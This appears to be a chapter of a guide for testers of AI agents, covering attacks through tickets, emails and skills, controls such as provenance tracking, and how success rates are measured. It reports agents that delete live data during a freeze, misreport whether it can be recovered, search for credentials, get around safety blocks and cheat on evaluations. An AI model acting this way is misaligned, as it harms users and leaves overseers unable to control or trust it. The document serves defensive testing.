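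The rates depend heavily on how harm is judged. Two models had to agree that harm had occurred and that the user's requests had stayed harmless. Accepting either model's judgement alone would have raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.6% to 28.4%. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used a model to simulate the services' responses.

The phrase "harmless requests" needs qualification too, because although each message may look innocent, few ordinary users steer an agent as persistently as the red-teaming model did. It kept sending follow-up messages, adapted to the agent's replies, until harm occurred or the turns ran out. Both judges found evidence of harm in the first exchange in only 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the full conversations.

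An earlier study, *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), assumed that the user was the attacker and split harmful goals into requests that each looked reasonable until the last step. Across 483 simulated cases and eight models, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. Two of the study's own comparisons make this figure less alarming. On 390 of the cases, agents took the harmful last step 73% of the time when asked for it without the build-up, compared with 95% with it. Success fell to 35.5% on a set of 32 tasks when the researchers used real file and browser tools and the attacker had to discover what the system contained.

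The models in that study are now old. Jung and colleagues ran the STAC method against four newer models, and it succeeded in 10.5% of scenarios on average. They made the agents carry out the whole chain, whereas the original test supplied the earlier steps as a ready-made history. They also used different judges and simulated services, so better models may explain only part of the drop.

STAC also tested a defense prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole conversation before each tool call. The prompt cut the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87% to 59%, but the rate was back at 87% by the third attempt. Asking a model to watch for chains is evidently a weak substitute for controls outside the model.

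Similar chains can form among skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that extend what an agent can do. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) draws on 4,000 public skills and finds that harmless ones can combine to produce malicious behaviour without being modified. *CompoSkill* (2026) reports a benchmark of 1,140 records built from professional workflows. It argues that safety is a property of the path through several skills, so a scanner that examines each skill separately will miss the risk. A client that approves skills one at a time should therefore retest the agent with the whole set installed.

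### EchoLeak

At least one such chain worked on a widely used commercial product. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents. Dingeto and Leeney describe an attack in which a malicious email caused Copilot to leak a user's data without the user doing anything.

An outsider's text had influenced how the assistant handled information that only the user should have seen. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped, because nobody had to click anything. A control would have had to work either where the outsider's text began to affect the handling of private data or where that data left the company.

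### Mapping the blast radius

A tester can map the blast radius from the inventory of tools and credentials. For each agent, the tester draws an arrow from every place where an outsider can leave text and an arrow to every system the agent can change. The tester then adds whoever reads those systems next, a step that is easy to forget. A hostile ticket could affect other employees through the ticket agent's saved notes. It could also affect people who have never used the agent, because the agent holds a database key.

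The map needs an outer boundary around everything the credentials and connections permit, and an inner one around what the testers actually reached. The outer boundary may include routes that would fail in practice. But if the report showed only the inner one, a short test would make the system look secure, because it would leave out routes the testers had no time to try.

To find the inner boundary, Huang recommends simulating the compromise of a low-privilege agent and tracking the effects on surrounding systems. The tester tries that agent's credentials and roles on neighbouring systems and checks whether other agents accept forged messages in its name. Huang also recommends repeating the test with agents that have different privileges. An agent with few rights of its own can still be dangerous if a more powerful one trusts its output.

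The unique phrase that testers plant in a fictional customer's ticket can also show how far text travels. Testers let the agents do a normal day's work in an isolated copy of the systems, then search every connected system for the phrase. If it turns up in the refunds agent's prompt, a customer can get text to the agent that pays out money. The phrase will disappear if an agent summarises the ticket, so testers should also plant a distinctive fact likely to survive rewording, such as an unusual product colour.

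Even a modest deployment has too many paths to test them all. Working backwards from the forbidden outcomes helps, as it did for X-AgentRed. For an unauthorised refund, the tester lists what can trigger a refund, then what can influence each trigger, and stops at something an outsider can write. Short paths are worth testing first because longer ones didn't reliably cause more harm in that study, and a two-step finding is easier to reproduce.

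The map goes out of date whenever someone adds an integration. Even a new calendar tool lets anyone who can send an invitation put text in front of the agent, which gives them a route to everything the agent could already change. The client should redraw the affected part of the map before turning the tool on.

### Controls that act on the whole chain

Tracking where data came from is the most thorough remedy. Software labels each piece of data with its source, keeps the label attached as the agent works, and checks it before any call that writes or sends data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone." For example, the false address in the account note might look ordinary, and only its origin shows that it shouldn't decide where the email goes.

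*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a prominent example, CaMeL, in which one model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks the origin of each value and applies security rules before every tool call. For the account note, a rule could require the recipient's address to come from the account owner's record, so an address taken from the note's text would fail.

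Studies disagree on how much CaMeL reduces agents' usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of seven steps across three applications. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

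Both results are believable because they concern different kinds of work. The AgentDyn tasks are deliberately demanding, since each also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party. The ticket agent does roughly the same thing each time, so a fixed plan would barely limit it. A fixed plan would limit an assistant far more if it had to read a supplier's instructions before deciding what to do.

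Zhang and colleagues try to avoid fixed plans with AGATE, which records the text an agent reads from registered sources and compares it with the text in outgoing calls. It works with three existing harnesses without changes to their code. In a trial, however, six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks ran into at least one refusal, because legitimate work also copies text from one place to another. Eleven tasks are too few for a reliable refusal rate. AGATE also missed some data that had been rewritten along the way, so matching text can still let a leak through.

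*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing tracking methods can slow agents down substantially, and that many systems leave the decision to a person when an action breaks a rule. Those decisions take staff time, which a benchmark's completion rate doesn't measure.

A simpler approach is to separate reading from writing. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend distinct roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. For example, an agent that reads tickets but can't issue refunds could pass requests to a second agent that issues refunds without seeing the tickets. If the first agent passes on free text, that text may include a hostile instruction. A form with a customer number, an order number and a reason chosen from a list gives an attacker far less room, though the values still need checking. The second agent can't respond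 to anything the form has no field for, so a person has to handle unusual cases.

The third remedy is to require a new decision before an action crosses into another system. AGATE ties each approval to the exact values in a call, so the approval no longer applies if the recipient changes. It also gives each approval an expiry time and limits how often the agent can use it. ASD's ACSC and its partners want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples of such actions include connections that leave the network. To prevent the leak, someone approving the billing summary would need to see that the Slack channel had outside members.

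Stronger protection can make an agent less useful. Ma and colleagues found five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. Of these, only Progent, which controls the agent's access to tools, remained effective when the attacks adapted. But in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn tests, Progent sharply reduced the agent's usefulness because accurate access rules are hard to write for a large set of tools.

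A tester can measure this trade-off for a particular client by running the attacks and a sample of the client's everyday tasks with each control on and off. The client may then put the strictest controls where agents seldom need to move between systems and a mistake is hard to reverse, such as between support and refunds, and accept looser ones between two internal note-taking tools.

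## When the agent oversteps without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority to finish a job. Suppose the ticket search is down when an employee asks the ticket agent for a summary. The agent should report the fault and stop, but it might use its database key to look through records unrelated to the request. A test made up only of attacks would miss this problem because nobody attacked the agent.

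A model that resists attackers well may still overstep. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and behaviour), Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to get users what they wanted. Testers therefore need both attacks and ordinary tasks with obstacles, such as a missing permission or a broken tool.

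### Misunderstanding, carelessness and known limits

An agent may overstep because it misunderstands the task. If an employee asks it to clear out old tickets, it may delete some that the company has to keep for a lawsuit nobody mentioned. Clearer instructions would probably prevent this. They help less when an agent has read a limit, appears to take it into account, and passes it anyway. According to Anthropic, for example, when a safety check blocked an action by an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to get around it, until a further check stopped it.

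It is hard to tell afterwards whether an agent misunderstood a limit or knowingly broke it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on models that attempted hacking exercises with set rules. The report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. All the models tried to cheat. When UK AISI asked them about it later, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and the institute thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. Because an agent's later explanation is weak evidence, a tester should keep the exact wording of each limit, check that it was in the prompt when the agent acted, and save any reasoning that came before the action.

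Agents can also mishandle secrets without breaking any stated rule. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, warn that agents may expose data in routine use because they fail to understand how sensitive it is. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how an agent that opens a settings file to find a key's name also reads the key's real value into its prompt. It may later copy that value into code. Docker cites GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub. Both companies sell security products, and the agents may not have caused the whole difference, since people who rely on them may also be less experienced.

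Sometimes secrets leak without any mistake by the agent. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in public copies of a settings file where Claude Code stores users' standing approvals. The product saved the secrets along with the approvals, so better judgement by the model would not have helped.

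Nobody has reliable figures for how often each problem occurs at work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 1.4% as credential misuse. About a fifth described significant or severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people complain only about what they notice. They may overlook an agent that completes its task with the wrong credential, because the result looks like a success, but a deleted folder is obvious.

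### The Replit database

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was to change, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

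Accounts differ on whether the deleted data could be recovered. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion, and had claimed that recovery was impossible. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and a press article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered the data. An entry in the OECD's international incident database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still refers to "permanent data loss", but an AI system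 wrote that text, and the evidence for recovery is better.

It is harder to tell whether the agent tried to deceive Lemkin. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent admitting, under questioning, that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and panicked. That admission may not explain what happened, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of what caused it. The agent's false statement about recovery could have been a cover-up or an ordinary error.

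The technical failure is clearer. Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible, which put the responsibility on his platform rather than on Lemkin's wording. Restricting the agent to a development copy, with no permission to change live data, would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. A tester who finds a similar freeze should check whether any software enforces it and, if none does, report it as a request to the model rather than a control.

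### Passwords exposed after a missing file

*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. It did similar things across ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes this to agents lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings.

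This looks more like carelessness than defiance, at least the first time. The assistant needed a few settings and took everything that might contain them. A repeat is harder to classify, because a warning from one session carries over to the next only if the software includes it in the new prompt.

The word "leaked" also covers exposures of very different severity. An assistant might show a password to the developer who already owns it, send it to the model's provider, save it in a log that colleagues can read, or publish it. A tester who finds a secret in an agent's output should trace where it went before rating the finding, and the company should replace the secret in any case. Keeping live passwords out of the assistant's environment would have prevented this exposure. An instruction to stop and ask when a file is missing would also have helped, but less reliably.

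### Workplace actions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, contains unusually detailed evidence from real work. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website, which the employee using it had not intended.

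An automated monitor found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). That rate is low, but a long task can take hundreds of completions, and a company whose agents produce a million a day could see up to 100 attempts daily. The attempts were most common when the model lacked access its task required or when a fault blocked its work. This is good evidence for including such obstacles in tests.

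In one such episode, an earlier version searched for credentials it lacked. This is the closest match for an evaluation that ISACA, an association for IT auditors, described in a sponsored post without citing a source. The match is uncertain because ISACA says the agent extracted credentials it had been expressly denied, while Anthropic says the credentials were missing and the agent tried to extract them.

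Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness inside the model. During many of these actions, its researchers detected internal activity that they associate with rule violations and security risks, even when the written reasoning mentioned neither. In a separate experiment, they cut off records of real sessions just before a destructive action and had the model continue each one many times. The model was less likely to take the action when it reasoned first. They used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

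The tests Anthropic ran before giving staff the model missed its most worrying behaviour, which emerged later, when staff used the model under monitoring. The testing team had 24 hours to look for dangerous problems, and its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions well. A ten-day penetration test has much the same weakness, so testers should run their own tasks and also ask to see logs of the agent's ordinary work.

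The final version took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but when it did, the consequences tended to be worse because it was more capable. A client comparing two models therefore needs to know what damage the failures caused as well as how many there were.

### How researchers build such tests

Most published tests of this kind combine a legitimate task, a stated limit and a tempting shortcut. The agent passes if it finishes the task within the limit, or stops and explains why it can't.

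The task has to resemble real work. In *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, Singapore AISI's researchers began with common types of agent, such as customer service agents, and picked jobs each type does, such as handling refund requests. They wrote a few tasks and then varied details such as the company policy or the people in the records. Where it helped, they told the agent which information it could share, either in its standing instructions or in a policy document. Without such guidelines, a tester and a client may disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI note that human and automated judges can reach different verdicts for the same reason.

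Shortcuts test an agent best when they arise naturally from the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that let them skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data, or tamper with the function that checked their work. Some tasks were independent, and others were chained together to approximate longer jobs.

Researchers can increase the temptation to overstep by making the task impossible. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a small student project, gave four models a sorting task under 24 combinations of pressure, difficulty and prohibition. When the task was impossible, the agents often broke an explicit rule to pass, and often wrote that they were doing so. UK AISI accidentally created a similar test when it misconfigured an exercise and made it unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the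 institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage because the institute had secured those systems well. Tests therefore need isolation and stop conditions even when they don't include an attacker.

Testers can vary the limit to measure how much a written rule achieves. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule against cheating, the next one forbade searching for the solution online, and the strictest listed prohibited behaviour and warned of automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the baseline to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

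Kouremetis also found that stricter wording increased cheating in four models. That result is less certain, because 1,518 runs allow only one attempt for each combination of model, exercise and prompt. The overall drop is large enough to make clear limits worthwhile, but given the remaining 8.5%, a company shouldn't rely on them to protect anything important.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results for the 20 models.

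| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These scores are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score, so a client shouldn't choose between the leading models on a difference of a point or two. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

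According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only the last plainly exceeds the agent's authority. In one example, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An office worker could do the same on a shared drive. Tampering with a scorer has fewer equivalents at work, though editing a failing software test so that it passes comes close. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a client can look up those most like its own deployment instead of relying on the average.

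Cheating on a score and exceeding authority can also happen together. Faisal reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. Research by Anthropic offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody has shown that a model's score on the tracker predicts how often it will overstep in a particular company, where the tools, permissions and instructions differ. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

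Models rank differently when there is an attacker. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that chose a model based on only one of these results could easily pick one that does poorly on the other.

### Uninstructed actions, and who has to fix them

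In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA formally defined this kind of failure in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action.

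A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a deliberately backdoored model. The agencies treat these as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. Under this definition, the Replit deletion is a control incident, but EchoLeak, in which a malicious email made Copilot leak data, is not.

Who has to repair what depends on whether there was an attacker. If a hostile ticket led the ticket agent to open another customer's records, the company should find out how the text got in, look for other tickets like it, and separate untrusted text from the agent's powers. If the agent opened those records because its search tool was down, there is no intruder to find, and filtering tickets won't help. The company then has to state the limit and enforce it, the product's maker may have to change what the agent can reach by default, and only the model's developer can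 train the tendency out of the model. Narrower credentials would reduce the damage in both cases, which is one reason to start with them.

A tester can often tell whether an attack caused the agent to overstep by repeating the task with the suspicious text removed. If the agent still oversteps, the text wasn't necessary for it to do so. The report should include this result, because a client who reads only "the agent accessed another customer's records" will probably assume an attack.

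The definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, so an agent can cause a control incident by breaking a limit that nobody wrote down. This is sensible, since no operator can list everything an agent mustn't do. But it means testers can't classify some findings without asking the client whether the limit existed. The agencies also define near-misses, in which no incident occurred but there was a foreseeable risk of one. An agent that tried to delete live records and failed only because the database was offline would probably count.

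When agents work together, it can be harder to tell who gave an instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents built on six models shared a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. No operator or attacker told them to cheat, so their actions would count as uninstructed, even though another agent's work had influenced them. Blocking a bad action is therefore not enough if other agents will still read about it, so whoever runs the shared record also has to remove the entry.

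The agencies recommend telling agents exactly what their task includes and excludes. They also tell organisations to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. For a company whose agent has overstepped, this means fixing the weakness the agent exploited as well as rewriting its instructions, because another model with differently worded instructions may find the same weakness.

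## How results are measured and what they show

An agent may act differently each time it receives the same input, so testers repeat each attack and report its success rate, which readers can easily misread.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so it depends on how many attempts the testers made in each.

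Suppose testers write 20 scenarios for the ticket agent and try each one 50 times, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%. If all 20 successes came from the same scenario, 5% of the scenarios succeeded at least once, and the client has one weakness to repair. If each scenario succeeded once, that share is 100%, and every attack worked within 50 attempts. Readers who see only the 2% can't tell which of these happened.

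Attackers can often try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A customer can easily open 50 support tickets, so the chance of success over repeated attempts is more relevant to the ticket agent than the chance per attempt.

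If an attack's true success rate were 3%, testers would still see no successes in 100 independent runs about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard, 100 runs without a success can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. Dividing three by the number of runs without a success gives this upper limit, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. At 3% per attempt, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

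These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The most likely reason for the gap is that the average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Once attacks have succeeded against the easy targets, those that remain are mostly hard ones, where further attempts rarely work.

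The formula can also underestimate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure, as in AgentRedBench, and so has a better chance on the next attempt. But if the developers have turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, 50 replays of the same text may amount to little more than one attempt. Measuring success after one, ten and 50 attempts is safer than calculating the later figures from the first.

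### Deciding what counts as a success

A program can score a run by checking the system's final state. For the ticket agent, it would check whether the stranger's mailbox contains the planted phrase or whether a customer record has changed. This method gives the same verdict every time, and nothing the agent writes can influence it. But it only detects harm that leaves a trace in the parts of the system the program checks. If the agent reads another customer's tickets and does nothing with them, the final state may show nothing wrong, so testers also need the record of tool calls.

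A strict definition of a successful attack can hide near misses. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, checked tool calls rather than the final state. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the intended tool with every number correct and the text values almost identical to the attacker's. Under such a rule, an agent that paid a thief £499 instead of £500 would count as having resisted the attack.

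An AI judge is a model that reads the record of a run and applies written criteria. It can assess things that a simple program can't, such as whether a summary misled the employee, but it also makes mistakes. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) compared their judge with human labels on 100 test cases, and the two agreed on 94.

That is good agreement, but it may not be enough when successful attacks are rare. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 1,000 runs and a judge misclassifies 6% of both the harmful and the harmless runs. It would miss about one success and wrongly flag about 59 harmless runs, so the measured success rate would be near 8% instead of 2%. A judge's error rates on harmful and harmless runs may differ, but a person should still read every run it flags and a sample of those it passes.

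Security scores also need a measure of useful work beside them, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a benchmark that measures both whether agents complete realistic tasks and whether they resist attack. A client should ask for the completion rate on everyday tasks with and without an attack present. An agent might stop working whenever it sees anything suspicious, which would let any customer disable the ticket agent by writing an odd ticket.

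### The 2025 hijacking evaluation

An early US government evaluation showed how much results can depend on the attacks used. In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, now credited to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then among the most resistant to hijacking, CAISI's name for this kind of indirect prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo's four simulated settings, which imitate an office, a travel service, Slack and a bank.

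The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The teams developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the higher rate did not come only from tuning the text to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

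Newer models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither percentage describes an agent that a company would deploy now. The gap between them still matters because a tester who had tried only the existing attacks would have reported a fairly secure agent.

CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's goals separately, ranging from sending an untrusted address a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, but some goals were much easier to reach than others, and running the malicious program was both easy and very damaging. A client should therefore see the rate for each forbidden outcome. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average from 57% to 80%. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%, so some goals must have been much harder than the average suggests.

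### The Gray Swan competition

CAISI and the UK institute later worked with Gray Swan and several AI developers on a much larger exercise, a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In more than 250,000 attempts, participants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

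Each scenario began partway through a legitimate task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of the attack in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

| Model | Successful attempts | Main scenarios with at least one success |
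|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of about 19,600 | 37 of 37 |

Hijacking attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack was less than three times as high. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a company that can quickly detect and block repeated attacks, while the rate per scenario is more relevant if attackers can keep trying.

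The percentages would also change under other reasonable definitions. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The requirement about the final reply also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also satisfied the judge, so its published rate is roughly half as high. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that mainly cares whether a record was deleted.

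Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have. The organisers also turned off filters and other safeguards outside the models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But participants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The results therefore compare models under particular conditions and don't predict how often a company's agent will fail.

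The comparison between models is reasonably fair but imperfect. Anthropic proposed the competition, its staff were among the paper's authors, and its models did best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which reduces concern about bias. But participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester who replays attacks developed on weak models may therefore find no failures in a strong model without having tested it seriously. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked on, so testers should report how often they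 could reproduce each finding.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

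A model that improves on a benchmark may still fail against a stronger attacker. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI models to search automatically for attacks in 100 simulated scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from weaker Gemini models in all or nearly all of the scenarios. Against a copy of itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320 allowed.

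The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The attackers also only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, which is less suspicious than stealing data. These rates don't apply to a Google product. But the same model looked almost perfect or clearly vulnerable depending on who was attacking it, so a test report should describe the attackers' tools, time and number of attempts as carefully as the target.

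### Automated test generation

People can't write enough tests by hand to cover every combination of tools, so researchers have AI models write them. SIRAJ, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2025, starts with a broad risk, such as leaking private information, and a list of the agent's tools. A model proposes specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and then writes several tests for each. Given its earlier tests, the model must make each new one differ in its expected sequence of tool calls or in whether the environment is hostile. Another model then rewrites tests that the agent refused, using the record of what the agent did.

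Zhou and colleagues report a gain in coverage of 2 to 2.5 times, where coverage is the number of distinct harmful outcomes and distinct sequences of tool calls in a set of tests. The share of all possible failures that the tests cover is unknown. For each combination of agent and risk, SIRAJ produced an average of 28.4 different sequences, compared with 15.6 for a method that wrote each test independently. That variety is useful, but it is a tiny fraction of the millions of sequences that 20 tools allow.

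The gain looks smaller once you consider how sequences were counted and how many tests SIRAJ had. The count covers the sequences the test writer expected, and in a check of successful attacks, the agent fully carried out only about six in ten of those. SIRAJ also found far more sequences than an existing fixed benchmark, which had 5.8, but it had over four times as many tests. With its set cut to the same size, SIRAJ had 6.6.

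*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) chooses each test based on earlier results. It uses one model to write a test, a second as the target and a third as the judge. It tries every category of risk once, then puts more of its testing budget into categories where it has found failures. In simulated agent tasks, CART found many failures in every model, while replaying a fixed set of tests found almost none.

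A company can't use CART's failure rates to predict how often its agent will fail, because CART is designed to return to weak spots, which raises the rates. In one 99-round run, two thirds of the tests after the initial scan went to two of the 12 risk categories.

The choice of models also affects the result. With Kimi K2.6 as the target and GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the failure rate ranged from 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge to 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in strictness may explain some of this gap, but when all the judges scored the same fixed tests, their rates differed by only 5.5 percentage points. A larger cause is probably that each verdict influences the next test, so different judges lead to different tests. Zhang and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so chance may also have contributed.

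Adaptive testing can also overlook problems that a fixed set finds. On one group of benchmarks, which tested text responses rather than real tool use, the researchers scored how well models stayed within the intended scope of their tools. For four of the seven models, the fixed tests found some risk and CART found none. The paper doesn't give the number of tests behind each score, so this could reflect a small sample. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep a fixed set to rerun after every change, and to use adaptive search to look for new problems.

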